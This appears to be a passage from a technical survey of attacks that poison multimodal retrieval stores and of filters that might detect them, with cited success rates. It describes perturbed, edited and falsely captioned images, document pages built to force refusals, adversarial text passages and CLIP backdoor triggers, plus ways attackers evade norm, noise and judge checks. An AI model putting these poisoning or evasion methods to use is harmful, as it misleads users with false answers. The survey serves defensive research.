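DualShield also guarantees that no change smaller than about 0.3, measured as the total length of the change, can break a match. Spread evenly over the 786,432 numbers in a 512 × 512 colour image, a change of that size is less than a tenth of one brightness level per number. The smallest attack in the test was over 130 times larger, so the guarantee is of little use for judging realistic attacks, and the measured success rates are a better guide.

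The paper reports that the defence hardly increased false matches between unrelated images. Four of the hashes had none with or without it, HybridHash's rate rose from 0.05% to 0.30%, and C-PDNA's stayed near 6%. C-PDQ matched every unrelated pair in both cases, so its perfect score against evasion is worthless. Leaving it out raises the white-box average from 11.8% to about 13.5%.

Even the low collision rates are hard to apply to a large store, because each was measured on 2,000 pairs drawn from only 100 images. At HybridHash's rate of 0.30%, a store of a million images would have 1.5 billion false matches. A test of 2,000 pairs could easily show no collisions even if the true rate would produce hundreds of millions of false matches in that store.

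DualShield also made some hashes worse at finding ordinary copies. The share of mildly edited copies missed by SSCD, the copy-detection network that Aubin and colleagues used, rose from 0.5% to 23.6%, mostly because of cropping and rotation. For NeuralHash, it rose from zero to 7.7%. An operator who adopted DualShield for SSCD would miss many of the cropped copies that an embedding search is supposed to find.

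### From a known list to a store of unknown images

All these studies match a new image against a list of known ones. A platform that blocks a banned photograph has its hash, and the attacker must escape that hash while keeping the picture recognisable. In a vector store, nobody has marked the poisoned images in advance, so the filter must detect that several unknown images, all chosen by the attacker, match each other.

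The evasion results apply directly when the attacker starts from a picture already in the store, such as a genuine product photograph with a new caption, because the stored picture serves as the known image. The collision results apply for the same reason, since the attacker's target is a genuine image. False matches are a worse problem for a store than for a list of known images, because a store grows with every upload while a list can stay the same size.

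Hardening is mostly not useful for filtering poisoned images, because the attacker supplies them and would not harden them. An operator could harden the store's own photographs to protect them against altered copies, but this would change their pixels and perhaps their embeddings. The remaining defense is to add noise during matching, which had a white-box evasion rate of 43.8%. It is also slow. DualShield used 100 noisy comparisons to decide each match and 5,000 more to calculate the guarantee, so an operator could use it only on pairs that a faster check had already picked out.

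The closest evidence on attackers who make several variants of one picture comes from a side experiment by Jain and colleagues. They made 50 altered versions of each of 100 photographs, all designed to avoid matching the original, and measured the distances between the versions. These were roughly equal to the threshold the versions had been made to escape. If the attack had flipped 11 of pHash's 64 bits at random in each version, two versions would differ by about 18 bits on average, rather than the observed 10 or so. The attack therefore seems to flip many of the same bits each time, presumably those closest to the median.

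Variants that all escape matching the original may still match each other often enough to form a group, which would help an operator slightly. However, the experiment didn't try to stop the variants from matching each other, as an attacker would if they expected the filter to compare them.

### Poisoned images that share no picture

The simplest way for an attacker to avoid near-duplicates is to ask an image generator for five separate pictures that support the same false claim, from different angles and in different settings. Their hashes would differ about as much as those of any five photographs, because the pictures share only their message. The closest published test used reworded text passages, and a word-overlap filter caught none of the poisoned groups.

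Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRP*, describe an attack whose images don't share a message. It starts from photographs unrelated to the target query and perturbs each one until its embedding is close to the query's. The system then writes its own captions for them. The poisoned images push useful results out of the top k, and the model gets the question wrong.

The tests used the full InfoSeek store, with three poisoned images per query and k = 3. Ju and colleagues counted only queries that the model answered correctly with the clean store and incorrectly without retrieval. An attack succeeded if a poisoned image was retrieved and the answer became wrong, whatever the wrong answer was. Attacks succeeded on 77.6% of these queries on average. Attacks that used the same photographs without the perturbation, or with random noise instead, never succeeded.

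A perceptual hash is unlikely to match the three images, because they come from different photographs. A separate copy-detection network would probably fail too. When Ju and colleagues switched to an encoder that the attack had not targeted, a poisoned image reached the top three for only 3% of queries, so the perturbation seems to move the embedding in the targeted encoder but hardly at all in others. Comparing the store's own embeddings is more promising, since the attack moved all three images towards the same point. But two embeddings that each have a similarity of 0.9 to a query can have a similarity as low as 0.62 to each other, well below the 0.93 that *Pixelis* requires for a near-copy.

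Processing the images on arrival did not reliably remove the perturbation. Of 100 successful attacks, 93 still worked after JPEG compression at 85% quality, 95 after a light blur and 96 after a 3% crop. Shrinking the images to 90% of their size and enlarging them again was more effective, but 74 attacks still worked.

The attack requires full access to the store's image encoder and to the model that writes the captions, which seriously limits its practical use. Access to the encoder is often easy to get because many stores use public ones such as CLIP, but the 3% transfer rate suggests that a store with a private encoder would be much safer.

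A single poisoned image forms no group for duplicate detection to find. How many images an attacker needs depends on k, the number of items retrieved. In one of Ju and colleagues' configurations, with k = 3, a poisoned image was always among the results, but the attack succeeded only 22.8% of the time with one poisoned image per query, compared with 95.2% with three. With k = 1, one image succeeded between 42% and 98% of the time, depending on the encoder and on how the researchers scored the answers. Retrieving more items therefore forces this kind of attacker to plant more images, although those images need not resemble each other.

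An attacker supporting a specific false answer often needs only one image, as Liu and colleagues showed when they tested duplicate removal. *Vis-Poison* edits the facts shown in a relevant image, and the edited image has no near-duplicate in the store unless the original is also there.

### Unaltered images with false metadata

MM-MEPA, an attack by Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, leaves the image exactly as it was and changes only its metadata, meaning the caption, tags or description. This works because many stores score an entry by both its image and its text:

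score = α · sim(query, image) + (1 − α) · sim(query, metadata)

where α sets the weight of the image. The attacker raises the second term by writing metadata that is close to the target query and contains the false claim. To avoid suspicion, the metadata must also keep a minimum similarity to the image. The attacker doesn't need access to the store's encoder or to the model that answers.

Edemacu and Shokri tested four encoders on two question sets, MultimodalQA with k = 1 and WebQA with k = 2, adding one false caption per query. They counted a trial as a success when the model's answer appeared word for word in the false caption. The table shows five of the sixteen combinations, all with BLIP-2 as the answering model.

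| Questions and encoder | Correct image retrieved before the attack | False caption retrieved | Attack success | Success after rephrasing the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA, CLIP | 96.5% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 48.5% |
| MultimodalQA, OpenCLIP | 97.8% | 43.5% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| MultimodalQA, SigLIP | 15.2% | 86.5% | 91.6% | 87.1% |
| WebQA, OpenCLIP | 78.5% | 94.1% | 66.7% | 62.9% |
| WebQA, SigLIP | 15.7% | 11.4% | 25.4% | 21.1% |

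The headline attack success rate of 91.6% comes from a system that found the correct image for only 15.2% of the questions before the attack. With encoders that worked properly on MultimodalQA, about half the attacks succeeded. Even that may be slightly too high, because with SigLIP on WebQA, attacks were counted as successful more than twice as often as the false caption was retrieved, so some of those successes were presumably coincidental. The attack is still serious, since OpenCLIP retrieved the false caption for 94.1% of the WebQA questions.

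The paper reports tests of two defences. The first rephrased the user's query before searching, in case the false caption depended on the query's exact wording. This lowered the attack's success rate by only a few percentage points. The second compared each caption with its image, because a false caption might fit less well. But the similarity scores of false and genuine captions overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them, which is unsurprising because the attack sets a minimum similarity in advance.

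A duplicate filter's usefulness depends on how the false metadata gets in. If the attacker uploads a second copy of a genuine image with a new caption, an exact hash finds it. The experiments appear to have used this version, pairing each false caption with the correct image, so even this simple filter might have stopped them. If the attacker instead edits the caption of an existing entry, as anyone can on some public sites, there is no new image for the filter to check. An operator who draws on such sites would need to record the text alongside the image hash and review entries whose text changes while the image stays the same.

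## Scoring whether an image's pixels look natural

Duplicate detection needs at least two matching images, so catching a poisoned image that has no copies requires a score for each image on its own, like perplexity for text. Some possible scores measure how improbable the pixels are, others measure signs of editing, and one tests whether the image's embedding depends on a fragile pattern of pixels. None of them can detect an unaltered photograph that an attacker has planted with a false caption.

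### Likelihood and reconstruction error

The closest counterpart to perplexity uses a generative model that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. The score for an image x with n pixel values is

f(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

which is the text formula with pixel values in place of words. The operator trains the model on images already in the store, scores each new image and flags those above a threshold. A perturbation should raise the score, because it adds small changes that the neighbouring pixels do not predict.

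The score mostly reflects how simple an image is. A blank wall is easier to predict than gravel, whether or not anyone has tampered with either image. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that generative models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, which the models had never seen, than to the kind of photographs they were trained on.

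A simple model shows how an image can be both very likely and very strange. Suppose the model treats the 3,072 numbers in a 32 × 32 colour image as independent draws from a bell curve, with mid-grey at zero and a standard deviation of one. Then

log p(x) = −½‖x‖² + constant

Nearly every image drawn from this model has a squared length close to 3,072. A uniform grey square has a squared length of zero, so its likelihood is about e¹⁵³⁶ times higher, yet the model would practically never produce one. Real generative models are far better, but they also assign higher likelihoods to smooth images. A likelihood threshold would therefore flag photos of foliage and gravel first, and a perturbed product shot on a white background could score as more natural than most clean photographs.

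One fix is to subtract the number of bits that a lossless format such as PNG needs to store the image, so that the score no longer penalises complexity. But a perturbation also makes the PNG file larger, so the correction probably removes part of the signal.

Reconstruction error avoids probabilities. The operator trains an autoencoder, which has one network h that squeezes an image into a short code and another network g that rebuilds the image from the code. The score is the average squared difference between the image and its reconstruction:

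e(x) = (1/n) ‖x − g(h(x))‖²

The short code has no room for unusual detail, so the autoencoder should reconstruct an unusual image with larger errors. This test is poorly suited to detecting perturbations because they are so small. If each pixel value changes by at most 8 of 256 brightness levels and the autoencoder removes the change completely, the score typically rises by no more than (8/255)² ≈ 0.001. An autoencoder that blurs hair or grass could easily make larger errors on clean photographs.

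An attacker can also shrink the perturbation with only a modest loss of success. Liu and colleagues varied its size in their perturbed-image attack on InfoSeek. The answer success rate was 94% with changes of up to 32 brightness levels and still 74% with changes of up to 8 levels. The smaller limit makes the perturbation's largest possible contribution to the reconstruction error sixteen times smaller.

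### Noise and frequency statistics

A cheaper approach measures the noise directly and needs no trained model.

1. Smooth the image with a denoiser D and subtract the result, which leaves the residual r = x − D(x).
2. Measure the strength of the residual in each block of the image, and compare the blocks with each other and with ordinary images.
3. Apply a Fourier transform F, which splits the image into waves of different frequencies, and compute the share of its power above a cut-off frequency c:

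H(x) = Σ₍|u|>c₎ |F(u)|² / Σ |F(u)|²

In ordinary photographs, power falls steeply as frequency rises. An unusually large H therefore suggests that someone has added fine noise, but film grain, dim light, heavy sharpening and scanning from a printed magazine can also raise H. An operator could reduce these false positives by comparing each image only with others from the same source, such as the same shop.

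Some attacks already suppress the traces that these statistics measure. The image-only attack by Ju and colleagues penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels of the perturbation, as well as visible differences from the original photograph. These penalties are meant to keep the image looking natural to people, but a smoother perturbation also has less high-frequency power. An attacker who knew the filter could add H itself to the penalties.

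### How far the embedding moves after a mild change

The most promising test examines why an image ranks well rather than how its pixels look. *DSPrompt* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that a genuine item ranks well because its relevant content places it close to the query, while a perturbed item is close because the attacker has exploited the encoder's sensitivity to small changes in its input.

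In symbols, a small perturbation δ moves the embedding of an image x to approximately

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

where the matrix J records how strongly each number in the embedding responds to each pixel value. The attacker picks the rare δ for which Jδ is large and points towards the query. Compression or blurring disturbs that finely tuned pattern, so the embedding should move a long way. The lighthouse in an ordinary photograph survives mild blurring, so its embedding should stay roughly where it was.

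CLIP is sensitive enough for such attacks. *Robust CLIP* (2024) tested 500 ImageNet photographs and found that changes of at most 4 brightness levels heavily distorted their embeddings. *DSPrompt* provides some further support. It adds a few trained inputs to each layer of the encoder to make it less sensitive to perturbations. Against the perturbed attack from *Poisoned-MRAG*, which the training had not included, it reduced the rate at which poison ranked first from 100% to 18% and the answer success rate from 60% to 12%. However, the training also taught the encoder to rank perturbed images lower, so the results do not isolate the effect of sensitivity.

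To turn the argument into a filter, the operator makes several mildly changed copies of each image, a₁(x) to aₘ(x), embeds them all and computes the average similarity to the original:

s(x) = (1/m) Σ cos(f(x), f(aⱼ(x)))

A low value of s means that the embedding is unstable, and the operator flags the image. Computing s requires m extra embeddings per image.

*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) measured this score on 100 ImageNet photographs, with perturbations of up to 16 brightness levels that moved each image's embedding towards an unrelated text. The table gives the similarities and their standard deviations for ImageBind, which encodes images, text, sound and other inputs. For the last column, the attacker designed the perturbation to survive JPEG compression.

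| Change made to the image | Clean | Perturbed | Perturbed to survive JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.88 ± 0.04 | 0.23 ± 0.07 | 0.73 ± 0.08 |
| Blur | 0.75 ± 0.09 | 0.21 ± 0.07 | 0.64 ± 0.09 |
| Random rotation, shift and scaling | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.26 ± 0.10 | 0.74 ± 0.09 |
| Colour changes | 0.89 ± 0.07 | 0.50 ± 0.19 | 0.82 ± 0.10 |
| Mirroring | 0.97 ± 0.05 | 0.40 ± 0.09 | 0.87 ± 0.07 |
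| Change of perspective | 0.94 ± 0.07 | 0.64 ± 0.38 | 0.87 ± 0.15 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.78 |

JPEG compression alone separates clean images from perturbed ones almost perfectly if the attacker doesn't expect the test. A threshold of 0.6 is about seven standard deviations below the clean average and five above the perturbed one. The change of perspective is much less useful because perturbed images' scores vary so widely. In *GapAttack*, Sawai and Zhou (2026) found a similar gap with their own two attacks on ImageBind. Over six such changes, clean images averaged 0.91, while images perturbed by the two attacks averaged 0.38 and 0.32.

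The last column describes an adaptive attacker, who included an approximation of JPEG compression when computing the perturbation. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* concludes that this defeats the test, because the scores now overlap with those of clean images. That seems a little too pessimistic, because if the JPEG scores follow bell curves, a threshold of 0.80 would still flag about 80% of these images and only 2% to 3% of clean ones. In a store of a million images, though, that means more than 20,000 false alarms. An attacker who optimised s directly, instead of only resisting JPEG, would probably evade the test more often.

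Making the image resist compression lowered its similarity to its target text from 0.77 to 0.36, which is still above the average of 0.29 between genuine images and their labels. Such an image could therefore outrank genuine photographs for a text query. The drop might matter more for a query that includes a photograph, because the genuine matches are usually much closer.

### Which changes to use

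A good edit barely moves clean embeddings, since moving them leads to false positives. *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* (2025) compared common edits and found that added noise moved clean embeddings the most, while mirroring and brightness changes moved them little. Mirroring also gave one of the widest gaps in the table, but it reverses any writing, so it may be a bad choice for invoices or street signs.

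*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that images perturbed to make CLIP misclassify them can be "falsely stable", meaning that small random noise moves their embeddings less than it moves those of clean images. The paper's explanation is that the attack pushes the image along the directions in which the encoder responds most strongly, and random noise has hardly any component in those directions. A rule that flags only large movements would miss such images, so the operator should calibrate each change separately and check unusually stable images as well as unusually unstable ones.

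The direction of the movement may be more informative than its size. *ATAC* (2025) makes several altered copies of an image and compares the directions in which their embeddings drift. For clean images the directions are scattered, while for perturbed images they agree, presumably because each edit weakens the perturbation and lets the embedding slide back towards its natural place. One simple way to measure the agreement is

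τ(x) = ‖(1/m) Σ dⱼ/‖dⱼ‖‖, with dⱼ = f(aⱼ(x)) − f(x)

which is 1 when all the drifts point the same way and close to 0 when they cancel out. With its own measure of agreement, *ATAC* reports an area under the curve of nearly 1, meaning that a random perturbed image almost always scored higher than a random clean one. Colour changes worked worst.

These experiments tested attacks on classifiers and captioning systems, not poisoned images in a vector store. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) also warns that simple detectors that measure how far an embedding has shifted assume all attacks cause similar shifts. The paper reports reasonable results from such a detector but proposes comparing images with a set of related captions instead.

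Results from an actual store give some reason for doubt. Most of the attacks by Ju and colleagues still worked after mild processing of the poisoned images, and the images nearly always kept their ranks. A poisoned image stayed in the top three for 98 of 100 queries after JPEG compression, 97 after blurring, 98 after cropping and 79 after shrinking and enlarging. If the perturbations were as fragile as those in the table, far more of the images should have dropped out of the top three.

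Different settings may explain part of the difference. Ju and colleagues compressed images at 85% quality, compared with 75% in Sawai and Zhou's test, and blurred them about half as strongly. Their attack also aims for a similarity 0.3 higher than that of the best genuine item, so an image can lose much of its similarity and still keep its rank. Retrieval rank is therefore an imperfect guide to s, and some of these images might still fail the test. An operator could check by computing s for images made with this attack.

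### The purification experiment

Liu and colleagues tried to remove perturbations instead of detecting them. Their purification method applies a linear transformation that destroys fine detail, including any perturbation, and then restores the picture with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They purified all 335,135 images in the OVEN store, along with the poisoned ones, and repeated their attacks.

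| Measure | Change after purification |
|---|---|
| Perturbed images: retrieval success | down 0.65 |
| Perturbed images: answer success | down 0.66 |
| Copies of the query's photograph: retrieval success | down 0.27 |
| Copies of the query's photograph: answer success | down 0.04 |
| Accuracy without an attack | from 0.82 to 0.70 |

This experiment measured the effect of cleaning the images, not how many poisoned or clean images a filter would have flagged. The result still indirectly supports the embedding-shift test, because most of the perturbed images lost their places in the retrieval results after purification altered their pixels.

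The copied photographs had no perturbation to remove, yet their retrieval success fell by 0.27, so purification must also move the embeddings of ordinary images. This probably also explains the lost accuracy and some of the 0.65 drop for perturbed images. A filter that flagged every image whose embedding moved after purification might therefore produce many false positives.

Purifying the store took about 23 hours on four A100 graphics processors, or about one second of processor time per image. Liu and colleagues consider this impractical at large scale. An operator who checked only new uploads could process 10,000 a day in under three hours on a single A100. Storing the original images and using purification only to check them would also avoid the loss of accuracy, but any poison the check missed would remain intact.

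### Realistic edits and forgery detectors

The perturbation tests rely on the attacker needing unnatural pixels to get an image retrieved. *Vis-Poison*, published in August 2026, avoids that need by starting from a genuine photograph that already suits the query and changing one detail. For example, if the query is how many toes a rooster has, a model bases its answer on the feet in the retrieved photograph, so the attacker only needs to alter the feet.

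The attack uses three AI models in sequence. A planner reads the question, the false answer and the photograph, and writes an editing instruction. An image editor carries out the instruction. A verifier checks whether the edited picture supports the false answer, and can send the planner feedback for another attempt. The attacker adds one image per query, controls no text and needs no access to the target system. All the models used to make the images ran on a single consumer graphics card.

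With one attempt per question, the procedure produced 4,416 verified images from 6,046 questions. The researchers tested 1,260 of these in stores of up to 30,000 photographs, where the system retrieved one image per query. Some systems searched captions written by a model, and others compared the query with image embeddings. In the largest stores, the system retrieved the poisoned image and gave the attacker's answer in 40.16% to 65.40% of attacks.

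These rates exclude the 27% of questions for which the first edit failed verification, though an attacker could try again. The questions came from WebQA, while the stores held general photographs from COCO and Flickr30k, two standard image collections. The poisoned image may therefore have had few relevant images to outrank, and a store that held the genuine photograph of the same subject would be harder to attack.

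Once a model had received the poisoned image, it gave the attacker's answer 86.9% of the time when the edit changed colours, 83.0% when it replaced objects, 58.0% when it changed counts and 53.9% when it changed layouts. Even when a model could answer correctly without any image, it gave the false answer 62.4% of the time on average after receiving the poisoned one. Retrieving three images instead of one lowered the attack's success rate only from 70.6% to 63.1%.

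A realistic edit leaves nothing for a perturbation test to detect. The image ranks well because it shows a rooster, and it still will after compression or blurring, so s should be about as high as for any other photograph. Its embedding stays close to that of the original. Likelihood and reconstruction error should also look normal, since image editors are trained to produce natural-looking pictures. The picture's only error is that it gets a fact about roosters wrong, and recognising that takes knowledge that pixel statistics do not contain.

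Forgery detectors look for traces of editing. TruFor, released in 2023, uses a neural network to extract a noise pattern that depends on the camera and later processing. It looks for regions whose pattern differs from the rest and combines the evidence into a score between 0 and 1. This works best when someone has pasted part of one photograph into another.

TruFor blocked seven of the 180 images (3.89%) from *Vis-Poison* at its default threshold of 0.5. The average score was only 0.11. A likely reason is that the editor, FLUX.2, regenerates the whole picture instead of pasting in a patch, which would leave a similar noise pattern everywhere. A lower threshold would catch more, but the test covered only poisoned images, so it can't show how many genuine ones would also be blocked.

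A detector trained to recognise AI-generated images might do better than TruFor. But it would also flag harmless pictures that shops or news sites had retouched with AI, and such pictures are now common.

Checking the captions was somewhat more effective, blocking 22.78% of the poisoned images. The researchers had a model describe each image, then screened the description for malicious instructions and checked its claims against the web. Captions tend to describe the main subject and skip the altered detail, so most of the false facts never reached the checker. Asking a model about specific details might expose more false facts, but the operator doesn't know which details the attacker's query concerns.

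### Poisoned document pages

Some stores hold pictures of whole document pages and retrieve them without extracting the text. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) attacked such stores with a single perturbed page, changing each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels. The perturbation had to get the page retrieved and make the model give a chosen response. In one version, the page was meant to be retrieved for every query and make the system refuse to answer. With a CLIP encoder and a store of 1,000 pages, it ranked first for every test query. It never ranked first with two newer encoders built for document retrieval, but pages aimed at a single query succeeded against them too.

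Shereen and colleagues tested three defences, but none examined the page's pixels or its embedding, so there is no detection rate for any image filter against this attack.

- Retrieving five pages instead of one cut the rate at which the model gave the exact refusal from 95% to zero. When the attacker computed the perturbation for five pages, the rate was 100%.
- Paraphrasing the queries hardly helped. The system still retrieved the page for 95% of queries in the attack on all queries, and every time in the attack on one query.
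- A vision-language model acted as a judge, scoring whether the retrieved page and the answer were relevant to the query and whether the answer matched the page.

The judge came closest to detecting the poison. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave both kinds of attack a score of zero on all three criteria, while SmolVLM, a smaller model, gave some of them fairly high scores. An attacker who included the judge when computing the attack got perfect scores from it. But pages made to fool SmolVLM still scored between 0 and 0.05 with Qwen, so a judge the attacker cannot identify might be harder to fool. The judge runs only after a query has retrieved the page, so it cannot keep poison out of the store.

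Noise statistics may be more useful for document pages than for photographs. The margins of a page exported from a word processor are exactly uniform white, so even a faint perturbation there would leave scattered darker pixels. Counting the distinct brightness values in the margins would reveal these pixels with almost no computing power. But scanned pages are already noisy, so an attacker could pass the page off as a scan. An attacker could also confine the perturbation to the printed area.

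## Checking embedding norms and local density

Pixel statistics fail when a poisoned image looks natural, but the image still needs an embedding that ranks well, and an operator can examine that embedding directly. The norm can reveal an image that ranks well because its embedding is long, and local density shows whether the embedding is near those of ordinary images or isolated. Almost all published tests of these checks used text stores or CLIP's training data, so their detection rates are only a rough guide for image stores.

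### Why long embeddings win under the dot product

For a query q and a stored item x at an angle θ to it, the dot product is

q · x = ‖q‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

In inner-product search, the query's length is the same for every item, so the ranking depends on ‖x‖ cos θ. If ‖q‖ is 1, a genuine item of length 1 with a cosine of 0.80 scores 0.80. A poisoned item with a cosine of 0.30 and a length of 2.7 scores 0.81 and ranks above it. Under cosine similarity, the extra length would not raise the poisoned item's score.

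A long embedding helps an attacker most when one item has to attract many different queries, because no single direction is close to all of them. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) changed text passages word by word to raise their average dot product with a set of training queries, then tested them on new queries. Against Contriever, a widely used text encoder, one passage reached the top 20 for 84.2% of test queries from Natural Questions, and with 50 passages, at least one did so for 99.4%. The adversarial passages' embeddings were much longer than those of ordinary Wikipedia passages.

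The defence that Zhong and colleagues tested shortens any embedding longer than a cap α:

clip(x) = x · min(‖x‖, α) / ‖x‖

(The paper prints the fraction upside down, which would make long embeddings even longer.) The table shows the effect on the attack with 50 passages.

| Cap on the norm | Retrieval accuracy without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 99.4% |
| 2.25 | 52.4% | 7.2% |
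| 1.75 | 53.4% | 0.6% |
| 1.50 | 52.2% | 0.2% |
| All norms equal (cosine similarity) | 49.8% | 0.0% |

Rescaling Contriever's embeddings lowers accuracy because Contriever ranks by the dot product, so the lengths of its embeddings carry useful information. CLIP's training uses cosine similarity, so rescaling its embeddings should reduce accuracy little, if at all.

The zero in the last row overstates the protection, since the attacker had optimised the passages for the dot product and did not adapt them to cosine similarity. Cosine similarity removes the advantage of a long embedding vector, but an attacker can still find a direction that ranks well. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) attacked encoders that rank by cosine similarity. In one simulation, ten passages promoting an invented phone competed with more than 8 million others. At least one appeared in the top ten for 76.2% of test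 queries, while ten plain copies of the advertisement never did.

### Norm filters on text stores

A norm filter flags long embeddings instead of shortening them. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* set the threshold at the largest norm among the clean passages, so the filter had no false positives on that collection. The filter removed the standard attack's passages. The researchers then added a penalty on embedding norm to the attack, and the new passages appeared in the top ten for 9.6% of queries about the chosen topic, compared with about 0% for earlier attacks. The filter still limited the attacker, because passages with shorter embeddings ranked highly for fewer queries.

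Other attacks do not produce embeddings with large norms. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) planted ungrammatical passages and found that their norms were hard to tell from those of clean passages. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, found that norms exposed their poisoned medical documents when the encoder was Contriever. They suggest this may be because Contriever gives longer documents larger norms. If so, a norm filter would also flag long genuine documents.

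### Recording norms in an image store

No published study appears to have measured the norms of poisoned images in a vector store. Most image attacks target cosine similarity, so the attacker has no reason to lengthen an embedding. The perturbation might still raise or lower the norm, because the attack's objective doesn't constrain it. An operator should therefore look for unusually short embeddings as well as long ones.

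Embedding length can matter in stores that merge an image with its caption. Liu and colleagues describe a retriever for *DSPrompt* that adds the two embeddings and rescales the sum to length one. If a system does this without first rescaling each embedding, a longer image embedding pulls the sum towards the image. For example, if the two embeddings are at right angles and equally long, the merged embedding has a cosine of 0.71 with the image embedding. If the image embedding is three times as long as the caption embedding, the cosine rises to 0.95. An attacker who controls only the image could use this to reduce the influence of an honest caption.

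Rescaling sets every norm to one, so the operator has to record the original value in a separate field when the encoder runs. Recovering it later means embedding the whole store again. A robust z-score then shows how unusual each norm is:

z(x) = (‖x‖ − m) / (1.4826 · MAD)

Here m is the median norm, and MAD (median absolute deviation) is the median distance of the norms from m. If the norms follow a bell curve, the factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to their standard deviation.

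If seven images have embedding norms of 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 14.0, the median is 10.1 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 0.2. Multiplying the MAD by the usual 1.4826 gives 0.297, so the last image has a robust z-score of 3.9 / 0.297, or about 13. Its ordinary z-score is only 2.3 because the outlier raises both the mean and the standard deviation. A handful of planted images can raise them enough that an ordinary z-score misses the whole group, but they barely move the median.

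Norms depend on the encoder, so the operator needs a new baseline after every model change. Separate baselines for sources such as shops and scanned archives may also help if their typical norms differ.

### Measuring how isolated an embedding is

The simplest density score is the distance from an embedding x to its k-th nearest neighbour, written dₖ(x). A large value means few other images are nearby. For embeddings of length one, the distance between two of them is √(2 − 2 cos θ), where θ is the angle between them, so the store's own similarity search is enough to compute dₖ(x).

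A single threshold on dₖ works badly when some parts of the store are naturally denser than others. A catalogue may hold thousands of similar shoes but only a few pictures of volcanoes. The local outlier factor (LOF) handles this by comparing an image's dₖ with those of its neighbours. The original version smooths the distances first, while a simplified version uses them directly:

LOFₖ(x) = (1/k) Σ dₖ(x) / dₖ(o)

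where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o. A value near 1 means that x is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a larger value means that it is more isolated than they are.

In the following example, each embedding is a single number and k is 2.

| Images | Positions | d₂ | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shoes | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.75 to 2 |
| Four volcanoes | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 to 2 | 0.75 to 2 |
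| New image | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.5 |

The new image's nearest neighbours are the shoes at 0.3 and 0.2, whose own d₂ values are 0.2 and 0.1, so its LOF is (0.6/0.2 + 0.6/0.1) / 2 = 4.5. A threshold on d₂ low enough to flag the new image would also flag all four volcanoes, but its LOF is well above that of any other image.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If F(r) is the share of images within a distance r of x, then

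LID(x) = lim r · F′(r) / F(r), as r shrinks to zero

If doubling the radius brings in eight times as many neighbours, the dimensionality is 3, because 2³ = 8. In practice, the operator estimates it from the distances r₁ to rₖ to the k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) ≈ −[(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ)]⁻¹

Genuine images tend to vary in a limited number of ways, so their neighbours lie along a few directions. An image pushed away from those directions may be nearly the same distance from all its neighbours, which gives it a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). Dimensionality-aware outlier detection raises each ratio in the local outlier factor (LOF) formula to the power of the neighbour's LID.

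Mahalanobis distance compares an embedding with a whole collection instead of its nearest neighbours:

M(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the average embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction. A deviation of 2 adds 2²/4 = 1 to the score in a direction where the variance is 4, but 2²/0.25 = 16 where it is 0.25.

For 512-number embeddings, Σ has 131,328 distinct entries, and with too few clean examples the operator cannot invert it reliably. Xian and colleagues address this by blending the measured covariance S with a simpler matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

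Σ = (1 − β) S + β (tr(S)/d) I

Here d is the length of the list, tr(S)/d is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets the blend.

This distance works less well in a store with many kinds of images. The mean embedding of shoes and volcanoes, for example, lies in the empty space between the two clusters, so an image placed there gets a low score. Fitting μ and Σ separately for each cluster would work better.

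### Why images and text need separate statistics

CLIP is trained to place an image closer to its own caption than to other captions. This is possible even when every image is far from every text, and CLIP-like encoders do place images in one narrow region and texts in another. Liang and colleagues called this the "modality gap" in 2022. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* reports an average similarity of only 0.29 between genuine images and their correct labels, which shows how wide the gap can be.

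Calculating anomaly statistics over image and text embeddings together can hide a poisoned image. Suppose that, along the line between the two regions, images centre on +0.4 and texts on −0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. An attacker who wants an image to match a text query moves its embedding halfway towards the texts, to zero. That is eight standard deviations from the image mean, but it is exactly the mean of a pool with equal numbers of images and texts, so every genuine image appears more anomalous than the poisoned one.

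Distances to neighbours have the same problem. An ordinary image's nearest neighbours are nearly all images, so adding captions to the comparison hardly changes its score. A poisoned image that has moved into the text region would have captions close by, so adding them would make it look less isolated.

The operator should compare images only with images and texts only with texts. If the store merges the two, the operator should record both embeddings before the merge, and a third set of statistics for the merged embeddings may also be useful. Embeddings concentrated in a narrow region may be a sign that the encoder is easier to attack. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* found that text encoders that give random pairs high similarity tended to be easier to attack, although it did not establish the cause.

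### Detection rates on poisoned CLIP training data

The closest test on images concerns backdoor attacks, which are a different kind of attack. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch of black and white pixels, to some training images and gives them all captions about, for example, bananas. A model trained on them learns to recognise anything with the patch as a banana. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on 2.3 million image–text pairs, 0.01% to 0.1% of them poisoned, then searched the resulting embeddings for the poisoned samples.

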